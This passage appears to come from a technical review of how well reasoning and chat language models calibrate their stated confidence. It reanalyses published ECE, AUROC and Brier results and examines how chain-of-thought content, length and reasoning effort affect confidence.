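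$$\mathrm{conf}=\mathrm{acc}+\mathrm{ECE}-2U.$$

So accuracy plus ECE is the highest mean confidence a model can have had, and the true figure may be lower.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports both mean confidence and ECE on LifeEval, a test that asks models to predict ages at death, so its results can be used to check whether accuracy plus ECE approximates mean confidence. For the six chat models, the sum is within about 3 percentage points of the reported mean. For Claude Sonnet 4, which was underconfident on average, it is more than 10 points too high. This estimate seems safe enough for clearly overconfident models, but not for models close to good calibration.

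### Did the models state lower confidence?

If every bin is overconfident, any fall in ECE must come from higher accuracy, lower confidence or both. Under that assumption, the table shows how much of the fall comes from each. A negative number means that the change in accuracy or confidence made ECE worse. The last three columns are calculations, not published results.

| Questions | Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | Fall in ECE due to accuracy | Fall in ECE due to confidence |
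|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | 0.097 → 0.657 | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.560 | −0.048 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 0.230 → 0.680 | 0.570 → 0.136 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.450 | −0.016 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 0.485 → 0.687 | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.202 | 0.070 |
| MMLU-Pro, non-mathematical | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | 0.560 → 0.646 | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
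| SuperGPQA, non-mathematical | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.402 → 0.402 | 0.460 → 0.327 | 0.86 → 0.73 | 0.000 | 0.133 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.81 → 0.69 | −0.026 | 0.128 |

The first three rows use results from Zeng and colleagues and the last three use results from Yoon and colleagues.

On AIME, the distilled model's ECE was less than a third of the chat model's, although its mean confidence was apparently about 5 points higher. Its ECE was lower because it solved many more of the problems. Undetected underconfidence could change this only slightly. For the distilled model's mean confidence to have been even 10 points below the chat model's 0.85, underconfident bins would have to account for about 0.07 of its ECE of 0.240. Even then, higher accuracy would still explain most of the improvement.

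The same calculation gives a similar answer for all the reasoning tasks that Zeng and colleagues used. The rise in accuracy accounts for about three quarters or more of the fall in ECE in all 12 comparisons between a chat model and a distilled model or R1 (three model sizes on four tasks). In five of them, the reasoning model's implied confidence was higher than the chat model's.

On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 20 points higher than V3's and its implied confidence was 7 points lower, so about a quarter of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, the whole improvement came from lower confidence, because the distilled model was slightly less accurate than the chat model but stated much lower confidence.

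Part of this contrast may come from the answer format. When Yoon and colleagues asked for plain numbers, as Zeng and colleagues did, the implied fall in confidence on NonambigQA was only from about 0.90 to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a lower ECE on mathematics alone can wrongly suggest that training has improved a model's calibration. They gave Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, further RLVR training on mathematics problems, and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight general sets. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2% and ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315. On the general sets, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. The implied mean confidence rose slightly on both, from 0.94 to 0.96 on mathematics and from 0.92 to 0.95 on the general sets. ECE fell on mathematics because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

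### Comparisons at equal accuracy

The best way to control for accuracy is to compare models that get the same share of questions right. The GLM pair on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA is the cleanest case. Both models answered 40.2% of the same 1,000 questions correctly, but the reasoning model had a better ECE (0.327 against 0.460), Brier score (0.348 against 0.459) and AUROC (0.572 against 0.516). Higher accuracy can't explain this improvement, though the reasoning model's confidence was still much too high and of little use for ranking answers.

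Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen and GLM-Z1 had lower ECE than their chat counterparts on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this difference, since neither model was more than about 1 percentage point more accurate than its counterpart.

The LifeEval comparison doesn't rely on implied figures. The reasoning and chat models guessed about equally well, but the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and the chat models 66.5%. Accuracy doesn't explain that gap, though other differences between the groups might.

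The reasoning model did worse in one comparison at equal accuracy. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a 32B chat model and a 32B distilled reasoning model were each right about 17% of the time on the factual questions that both attempted. The distilled model was worse calibrated because it was more confident, with an implied mean confidence of about 0.82, against 0.77 for the chat model. On the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and V3 attempted, however, R1 had the lower implied confidence, at 0.66 against 0.77.

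Mathematics and science are harder to check, because a chat model and a reasoning model of the same size are rarely equally accurate, though models of different sizes sometimes are. On SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-V3 got 39.3% right and the much smaller R1-Distill-14B got 40.7%. The distilled model's ECE was only 0.041 lower than V3's (0.386 against 0.427), but 0.128 lower than that of the chat model of its own size, which was 11 points less accurate. V3's AUROC was slightly higher than the distilled model's (0.645 against 0.633). V3 and the distilled model differ in size and base model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reasoning advantage on such questions would shrink a lot if accuracy were equal.

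A better test would be to run each model many times on every problem and keep only the problems that both models solve about equally often, but neither team did this.

### AUROC and the Brier score

AUROC is a useful second measure because a model can't improve it by stating the same confidence and getting more answers right. But AUROC depends on how difficult the questions are for a model and how much that difficulty varies.

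For example, suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model states 90% confidence on the easy ones and gets 90% of them right. It states 50% on the hard ones and gets 10% right. After more training, it gets 70% of the hard questions right, but its stated confidence doesn't change. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and its ECE halves from 0.20 to 0.10. But its AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.66, because its low-confidence answers are now usually right instead of usually wrong. Its Brier score is 0.17 both times, since an answer with 50% confidence contributes 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Depending on the score, the model got better at stating confidence, got worse or stayed the same, although only its accuracy changed.

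AUROC can also rise with accuracy. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that stated confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better where models were more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.71, but it covered only six combinations of model and question set, and chance could explain it (p = 0.11).

The Brier score is easiest to interpret when the models being compared have equal or nearly equal accuracy. A model that gets about half the questions right can score 0.25 by always stating 50% confidence. On NonambigQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.303, worse than if it had always stated 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.241, slightly better than always stating 50%.

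*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the M-ratio for language models, a measure from psychology that is meant to correct for how well someone does the task. The M-ratio divides meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong decisions, by d′, which measures how well the decisions themselves separate the alternatives. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information available for the decision. The paper acknowledges that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of task performance.

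The M-ratio also isn't well defined for open-ended questions, which don't involve a choice between two alternatives, according to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). That paper instead applied a measure based on information theory to token probabilities. Its first two versions reported that less accurate models used the information they had more efficiently, but that finding disappeared after the automatic scorer was corrected for a bias related to answer length. So these measures aren't yet a good substitute for comparing models at equal accuracy.

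### The correlation between accuracy and ECE

Mei and colleagues found that ECE correlated negatively with accuracy across question sets within individual reasoning models, from −1 for Gemini to −0.69 for Claude. For at least three of their four models, the ECE on a question set mostly reflected how many questions the model got right. This is another good reason to distrust comparisons of ECE between models with different accuracies.

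Claude's correlation of −0.69 is weaker than R1's, but the difference may be due to chance. With five question sets, the usual 95% interval around Claude's correlation runs from about −0.98 to +0.49.

Mei and colleagues also suggest that a well-calibrated model should have a correlation near zero between ECE and accuracy. That is true, but some badly calibrated models would too. A model that was 30 points overconfident on every question set would have an ECE of 0.30 on each, regardless of its accuracy.

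How much mean confidence changes with accuracy is more informative. Wang and colleagues measured this for a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained with an extra penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. That is about a quarter of the drop needed to match the fall in accuracy, even though the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence across all eight mathematics sets was fairly high, at 0.77.

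### The hard-easy effect

People are also most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* explains it as a form of regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. When questions get harder, accuracy drops much more than confidence does, so overconfidence grows even without vanity or wishful thinking.

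This suggests a rival explanation for the advantage of reasoning models. Perhaps reasoning training just makes questions easier for a model, and leaves the link between difficulty and confidence as it was. Suppose that a chat model and a reasoning model both follow the rule

$$\mathrm{conf}=0.6+0.3\,a,$$

where $a$ is accuracy on a set of questions. If the chat model gets 30% right, it states 69% confidence on average and is overconfident by 39 points. If the reasoning model gets 70% right on the same questions, it states 81% and is overconfident by 11 points. It looks much better calibrated, but the chat model would do just as well on questions that it found equally easy. On a set where either model got 95% right, it would be underconfident by about 6 points.

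The AIME results fit this explanation well. The distilled model's accuracy was 56 points higher than the 32B chat model's, and its implied confidence was about 5 points higher.

Other results don't fit a single rule under which both kinds of model would state the same confidence at the same accuracy, and no lower confidence at higher accuracy. GLM-Z1's implied confidence was 13 points lower than GLM-4's when both got 40.2% right. On GPQA, R1 apparently stated lower confidence than V3 even though it was more accurate. On LifeEval, the hard-easy effect was much weaker in the reasoning models than in the chat models, although remembered life tables may explain part of that difference.

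The regression account also allows for a real improvement. If the hard-easy effect comes from noise in a model's estimate of its own accuracy, a long chain of thought might reduce that noise, and confidence would follow difficulty more closely. The model would then be estimating its uncertainty better, and the gain would not be a side effect of higher accuracy. But this can't explain the distilled 32B model's results on the shared factual questions, where confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same.

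## What in the chain of thought changes the stated confidence?

Hedging words and discarded alternatives in the chain of thought lower a reasoning model's stated confidence. When researchers removed them from one model's chains, the model gave almost the same answers but became much more overconfident. Yoon and colleagues conclude that slow thinking itself makes reasoning models better calibrated. Their experiments are fairly convincing evidence that the text of the chain affects stated confidence, but less convincing about which parts of it do. Later work suggests that low confidence can also cause a model to backtrack.

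According to Yoon and colleagues, a model adjusts its confidence as it works. To illustrate this, they stopped R1-Distill-Qwen at every token of its chain on the question about the Council of 500. Its answer was always Cleisthenes, but its stated confidence rose when the chain confirmed that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when the chain turned to Pericles, a later Athenian leader, and recovered once the chain ruled Pericles out.

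### Stopping the chain early

To see whether this happens in general, the researchers cut chains on TriviaQA and NonambigQA at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to full length. At each cut they made the model give its answer and confidence, and they fitted a straight line to each score. These are the slopes on TriviaQA, apparently per tenth of the chain:

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
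| Qwen2.5-Instruct | chat | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| GLM-4 | chat | +0.007 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| GLM-Z1 | reasoning | +0.009 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | chat | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | +0.006 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | hybrid | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | hybrid | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

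All four reasoning models improved as their chains went on, although Qwen3's trend in ECE was not statistically significant. The chat models showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, the chat models that the researchers plotted had their best Brier scores with no chain at all. (GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep have identical slopes for ECE, AUROC and the Brier score on TriviaQA. That may be a coincidence of rounding, or a copying error like the probable one in the main results.)

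Yoon and colleagues used these two datasets because accuracy stays fairly stable when a chain stops early. But GLM-Z1's accuracy still rose by about 9 percentage points over the whole chain, while its ECE fell by about 0.16. If the model was overconfident throughout, higher accuracy explains more than half of that fall. EXAONE-Deep's results on NonambigQA are better evidence. Its ECE also fell by about 0.16, but its accuracy rose by only about 2 points, so the model must have lowered its confidence.

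The interruption itself could also cause part of the poor calibration at early cuts. Reasoning models learn to answer after a finished chain, and a fifth of the way through, the text may not have reached an answer. Even if calibration improved steadily with later cuts, that would not identify which part of the chain caused the improvement.

### Removing hedges and alternatives

Yoon and colleagues took R1-Distill-Qwen's finished chains of thought, removed one component at a time, and had the model answer again from what was left. In one version, they cut the inserted passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. For two others, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the chains. One rewrite removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed alternatives and backtracking, keeping only the reasoning that supported the final answer.

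| Version of the chain | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original in all three edited versions, so the changes in ECE come from the stated confidence rather than the answers. This is causal evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on what its chain contains. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most, to about the same level as having no chain. But the shortened chain still helped the model rank its answers, with an AUROC of 0.728 on NonambigQA against 0.618 without a chain.

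### Why did AUROC rise without the hedges?

Yoon and colleagues found that removing hedging phrases from the chain of thought made calibration worse (measured by ECE) but made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC). On TriviaQA, the model then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and it was generally right when it stated 95% and wrong when it stated 65%.

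The published scores are enough to work out roughly how good this split was. Suppose the model used only these two levels. Let $h$ be the share of right answers that got 95%, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that got 95%. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+h-f).$$

An AUROC of 0.837 means that $h-f$ is 0.674. If both levels were overconfident, mean confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 0.726 + 0.109 = 0.835, so about 62% of all answers must have got the higher level. Solving for the rest gives $h=0.80$ and $f=0.13$, and these accuracies:

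| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62% | 94% |
| 65% | 38% | 38% |

These figures imply a Brier score of 0.152, close to the published 0.154, so treating the stated confidence as two levels seems about right. Nearly all of the calibration error comes from the lower-confidence group, where the model stated 65% and was right 38% of the time. A user who checked only those answers would have caught most of the mistakes.

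Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise in AUROC to the use of just two levels, but, as with the multiple-choice results, using fewer levels doesn't in itself raise AUROC. The original model's levels above 60% were in the right order, so merging them would have lowered AUROC. Some answers must have moved between high and low confidence, mostly in the right direction.

A likely reason is that R1-Distill-Qwen also hedges when it is right. In one of the paper's sample chains, the model correctly identifies Denmark as the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant, then adds "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". Without such remarks, the model can rate a right answer of this kind at 95%, while a chain with a real conflict in it stays at 65%. On this reading, hedges lower confidence for both right and wrong answers, which helps a model that is too confident but adds noise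 to the ranking.

### Were the edited chains realistic?

The same sample chain shows a problem with the editing. When GPT-4.1 removed the hedges, it turned guesses into statements of fact. The order "might be" Danish in the original chain and is Danish in the edited one. In the original, the model does not recall a similar order in Sweden or Norway, but in the edited chain, those countries have none. A model that continues from such statements has good reason to state high confidence.

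The version without alternatives changed even more. It also lost the hedges, and five paragraphs shrank to a few sentences. The rise in ECE to 0.161 therefore combines the effects of missing alternatives, missing hedges, a firmer tone and a much shorter chain. ECE rose by about 0.05 more on TriviaQA and 0.08 more on NonambigQA than when only the hedges were removed, but that difference isn't due only to the missing alternatives.

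The researchers checked 100 chains from each rewrite and approved 91 of those without hedges and all 100 without alternatives. They checked whether GPT-4.1 had followed its instructions and kept the remaining content faithful to the original, but not whether the result looked like anything R1-Distill-Qwen would write. A fairer test would sample many chains for each question and compare stated confidence between those that happen to contain alternatives and those that don't.

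### Showing chat models how to think slowly

Yoon and colleagues avoided the editing problem in another experiment by having the models write their own chains. They gave three chat models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking on other TriviaQA questions and asked them to reason similarly. They compared the results with those from a two-turn prompt, which asks for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next. The one-turn prompt from the main benchmark often gave better results than the two-turn prompt, so the table includes it too.

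| Model | Prompt | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | one turn | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| | two turns | 0.135 | 0.714 | 0.309 | 0.658 |
| | slow-thinking examples | 0.091 | 0.784 | 0.269 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4 | one turn | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| | two turns | 0.150 | 0.631 | 0.338 | 0.573 |
| | slow-thinking examples | 0.029 | 0.796 | 0.126 | 0.715 |
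| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | one turn | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| | two turns | 0.118 | 0.712 | 0.326 | 0.670 |
| | slow-thinking examples | 0.096 | 0.798 | 0.279 | 0.759 |

GLM-4's fall in ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 is the most striking result, but its starting point was unusually bad because of the two-turn prompt; with one turn, its ECE was already 0.084. The improvement is still large, bringing GLM-4 level with its reasoning counterpart GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA and putting it well ahead on NonambigQA, where GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.209. GLM-4's base model had been trained on a lot of synthetic reasoning data, so a few examples may have been enough to bring out behavior it had already learned.

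The other two models gained less. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct closed slightly less than half of its ECE gap with R1-Distill-Qwen. On NonambigQA, its AUROC was lower with the examples than with the plain one-turn prompt.

Accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly for most of the models, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration. A general lowering of confidence can't explain all of it, because that would leave AUROC unchanged. But the comparison doesn't include chat models given three examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Examples of any kind can teach a model how to use a confidence scale, so without that control it is hard to know how much of the gain is due to slow thinking.

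### Is stated confidence a summary of the chain?

*Read Your Own Mind* offers an explanation for why a long chain would help. It compares two views of where stated confidence comes from. In one, the model has a hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and reports it. In the other, which the paper calls self-sampling, the model has no such estimate that it can use, so it first has to generate possible answers in its chain. The percentage it states then summarizes how much those answers disagreed.

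The second view treats a long chain as a cheap version of asking the same question many times. If ten separate attempts all give the same answer, it is probably right. If they give five different answers, it probably isn't. A measure called semantic entropy works this way. It groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. A low value means that the answers mostly agree.

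The experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions from five datasets, from school arithmetic to SimpleQA. Without a chain of thought, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With a forced chain of up to 500 tokens, AUROC rose to 0.80. Mean confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of thinking raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Semantic entropy from ten short answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.89, for a similar number of tokens.

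These are large gains, but the questions range from very easy to very hard. Stated confidence can get a good AUROC on such a mixture by being lower on the hard datasets, even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers within any single dataset. The paper also doesn't measure ECE, and an average stated confidence of 80% on wrong answers is still far too high.

To test the self-sampling view, the researchers gave DeepSeek's chain of thought to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed every candidate answer in the chain and then predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of that prediction to measure uncertainty. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, this entropy separated right from wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. The researchers take this as a sign that almost all of the confidence signal is in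 the text and that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate to report.

The two measures have similar AUROCs but only partly agree on individual questions. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other's rankings. DeepSeek was also prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so its chains contain remarks such as "My confidence is high". The reader could have relied on those remarks without weighing any alternatives. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself.

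There is evidence of a hidden estimate, so the claim that none exists goes too far. On factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 without a chain of thought, which is weak but above chance. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence depends partly on an internal estimate, and their further tests suggest this estimate is a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A model could easily use both this estimate and the text of its chain.

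### Most chains propose only one answer

If stated confidence summarises competing answers, chains of thought should contain more than one answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked for competing answers in chains from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen. They identified sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of chains, every such sentence gave the same answer. The models reached it five to nine times on average before finishing, so most of the backtracking rechecked an answer rather than changing it.

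This is a problem for a strict version of the self-sampling view, because a sample in which every answer agrees would justify near-certainty most of the time. A looser version could still hold, because the count left out tentative mentions such as "Maybe the answer is X", and in the Council of 500 example, Pericles was only mentioned tentatively. The questions were also mathematics and multiple choice, where a model can recalculate. On trivia, it may have little to do except bring up other names.

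### Signs of doubt are poor signs of error

Whatever a chain contains, it can only improve the ranking of answers if it differs between right and wrong ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this for nine kinds of behavior in 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, some of which also accept images. GPT-4o labelled each response for behaviors such as expressing doubt or correcting an earlier step. The researchers then calculated what they call the lift of each behavior $b$:

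$$\mathrm{Lift}(b)=P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ present})-P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ absent})$$

Thinking models expressed doubt, tried hypotheses and corrected themselves several times as often as chat models. For example, self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the chat models' responses. But a wrong answer can follow these behaviors nearly as easily as a right one. The table gives the lift in percentage points for the text models. The last column compares eight attempts at the same mathematics problem by Qwen3-4B with thinking on, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect it.

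| Behavior | Lift, all text models | Lift within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | −14 | +1 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1 | +5 |
| Self-correction | +12 | +27 |

Expressed doubt is associated with wrong answers overall, but it is almost no help in predicting which attempts at the same problem are wrong. It seems to reflect how hard the problem is for the model. This fits the rise in AUROC when Yoon and colleagues removed the hedges. Self-correction is more informative. Attempts that included a correction were more likely to be right, so a model would often be wrong to lower its confidence each time it corrected itself.

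Nyandwi and colleagues provide indirect evidence about stated confidence, since they did not ask models for it. They had GPT-4o label whether the certainty expressed in a chain matched the strength of its reasoning. The text models were right in 99.6% of the responses labelled as a match and 20% of the others, and this 80-point lift was one of the highest of the nine behaviors. However, GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, so the label may largely record whether the answer was right.

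### Stock phrases and repetition

Some phrases in the chain of thought are associated with high confidence but have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that predicts confidence from the short phrases in a chain in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions rather than as a stated percentage. In a distilled Qwen model, fragments such as "looking options" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, and "really stuck" with lower confidence. The same phrase often had opposite effects in different models.

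The researchers then told each model either to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence or to use them. They conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence, because avoiding them lowered ECE in most models. But using them also lowered ECE in several models. Qwen3's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when it avoided the phrases and to 0.167 when it used them. With either instruction, its accuracy rose by 6 or 7 points and its implied mean confidence also rose. In four of the six reasoning models, implied confidence fell when the model had to use the phrases. The correlations may be real, but the experiment doesn't show that these phrases raise confidence.

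Repeating an answer is a more plausible cause of unearned confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) examined models that accept images. On one set of visual questions, wrong final answers had a higher probability when they appeared more often in the chain. In a small follow-up experiment, a model reasoned and answered again with all its earlier replies in view. After one extra round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, with no gain in accuracy. These results, too, concern token probability rather than stated confidence, but if reasoning models typically propose the same answer five to nine times, as Cheng and colleagues found, repetition could easily raise their stated confidence as well.

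### Does thinking change the internal error signal?

Thinking may give a model better information about its mistakes, or it may only help the model express information it already has. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect them. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.990 with thinking off and 0.989 with thinking on. But the same probe could not predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 with thinking off and 0.50 with thinking on).

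The probe read the activations for the prompt, before the model had written any of its chain of thought, so thinking had almost no chance to affect the internal signal. The result is therefore little evidence that thinking adds nothing to that signal. The thinking runs were also very unusual. They averaged only about 90 tokens, and accuracy on problems with a planted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, so they aren't a good example of slow thinking. The experiment does show that a model can represent an error internally without acting on it, but it doesn't show whether a normal chain of thought helps.

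### Short chains and high confidence

On GPQA and SuperGPQA, Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models stated lower confidence after longer chains and were also less often right. The drop in confidence was largest in DeepSeek-R1. Yoon and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect when they cut chains short, but they were comparing longer and shorter versions of the same chain. Zeng and colleagues compared chains on different questions, and hard questions tend to produce long chains, low confidence and wrong answers.

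Below about 10,000 tokens, ECE hardly changed with length. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have fallen about as fast as their accuracy. That is a good sign, since confidence usually falls far too slowly as questions get harder. Beyond 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly in the smaller models, whose confidence no longer fell as fast as their accuracy.

Length and confidence may be linked by more than difficulty, because Cheng and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence affects how long it keeps thinking. They asked models to rate their confidence in each answer as they proposed it, and used the difference between the internal activations at high and low ratings as a "confidence direction". Adding this direction to the activations after a proposed answer made the models 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait"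 or "But", and subtracting it made them 36 to 42 points more likely. When the researchers kept adding it from the middle of a chain onwards, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, and when they subtracted it, the models wrote up to about 2,500 more. Accuracy changed little.

A direction that separates continuing from stopping changed the amount of backtracking as effectively as the confidence direction did, but it moved stated confidence less than a third as much. So in ordinary chains, backtracking is at least partly a result of low confidence. Yoon and colleagues' edited chains suggest that the text also affects confidence. But when a model backtracks more and states lower confidence, the backtracking may not be what lowered it.

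This confidence may also depend more on whether the model commits to an answer than on whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let models either commit to an answer or abstain. Stated confidence tracked that choice more closely than it tracked correctness, even in reasoning models that had their own chain of thought in context.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that some contexts around a problem made models reason more briefly. In each of these contexts, the models gave the maximum confidence score significantly more often than in the baseline. The problems were the same, so difficulty can't explain the increase. The shorter chains may have raised confidence by leaving out checks and doubts, or the context may have raised confidence first, leading the models to stop sooner.

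## Does longer thinking keep improving calibration?

Longer thinking doesn't reliably keep improving calibration. Some thinking is usually better than none, but beyond that, more thinking improves calibration mainly on questions where it still corrects wrong answers. On questions the model can't work out, more thinking tends to raise its stated confidence without making it right more often.

Claims about "longer thinking" often confuse the effect of thinking at all with the effect of thinking for longer. When Yoon and colleagues turned thinking on in Qwen3 and asked for verbal labels, calibration improved even on questions where accuracy hardly changed. Calibration also improved as a chain of thought unfolded, but this doesn't settle whether longer thinking keeps helping, because they cut the chains off before the point where the model would have stopped. After that point, calibration could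 level off or get worse.

### Low, medium and high effort

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's interface offers these three settings for o3-mini. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many thinking tokens each setting would use and set a matching token budget. They left out DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, which didn't offer enough control over the length of thinking. Most of their results are averages over the two models.

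On GPQA's hard science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, apparently in percentage points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, so calibration improved because they got more questions right, not because they became more cautious. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither score changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

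On average across all the datasets, accuracy and calibration both improved with more reasoning effort. But the paper's abstract lists as a general finding that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The conclusion fits the results much better, because it adds that this happens especially on tasks where deeper reasoning doesn't raise accuracy.

The researchers also support the general claim by pooling answers from all the datasets. At higher effort, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and accuracy fell in some of the bins in that range, such as 90% to 95%. But this can happen while calibration improves. Suppose a group of answers goes from 70% confidence and 40% accuracy to 92% confidence and 80% accuracy. The gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 12. If the other answers in the 90% to 95% bin are 90% accurate,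 adding this group still lowers the bin's accuracy.

A further test used only questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence, which rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reinforces the original mistake. They compare this with a 2006 psychology study by Shynkaruk and Thompson, in which people became more confident when they had more time to think, even if their answers stayed the same.

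This is good evidence that longer thinking can make o3-mini more confident in its mistakes, but the test can only detect harm because of the questions chosen. If a model states 5 points more confidence in every answer after thinking for longer, its calibration looks 5 points worse on questions it always misses and up to 5 points better on questions it always gets right. The researchers don't report the matching test on questions the models always answered correctly, so the 7-point rise could reflect a general increase in confidence rather than one specific to wrong answers.

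A smaller problem with the GPQA result is that at higher effort the models more often failed to give an answer in the requested format, especially on science questions full of notation. If the scores leave out those responses, they don't cover exactly the same questions at each effort level.

The format in which models state their confidence may also matter. Mei and colleagues asked for plain numbers, and when Yoon and colleagues did the same, even turning thinking on in Qwen3 left ECE unchanged on NonambigQA. The difference between the results for turning thinking on and for thinking longer could therefore come partly from how the two teams asked for confidence.

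### Making a model continue after it has finished

Yoon and colleagues lengthened the chain of thought more directly, by adding the word "Wait," at the end of each finished chain and having the model continue. They repeated this for several rounds. On NonambigQA, the Brier score did not consistently improve. They conclude that the quality of slow thinking probably matters more than the quantity.

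That reading is reasonable, although the experiment used only trivia, where another round of thinking has little new to find. Prompting models to keep thinking doesn't seem to work well on mathematics either. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this on GSM8K and MATH-500 and found that the models' output became more random with repeated prompts. According to the paper, the early gains in accuracy were largely an illusion created by this randomness, not the result of better reasoning. The experiment measured the spread of the models' output, not their stated confidence. Still, if extra rounds mostly make the answers more random, there is little reason to expect them to make confidence more accurate.

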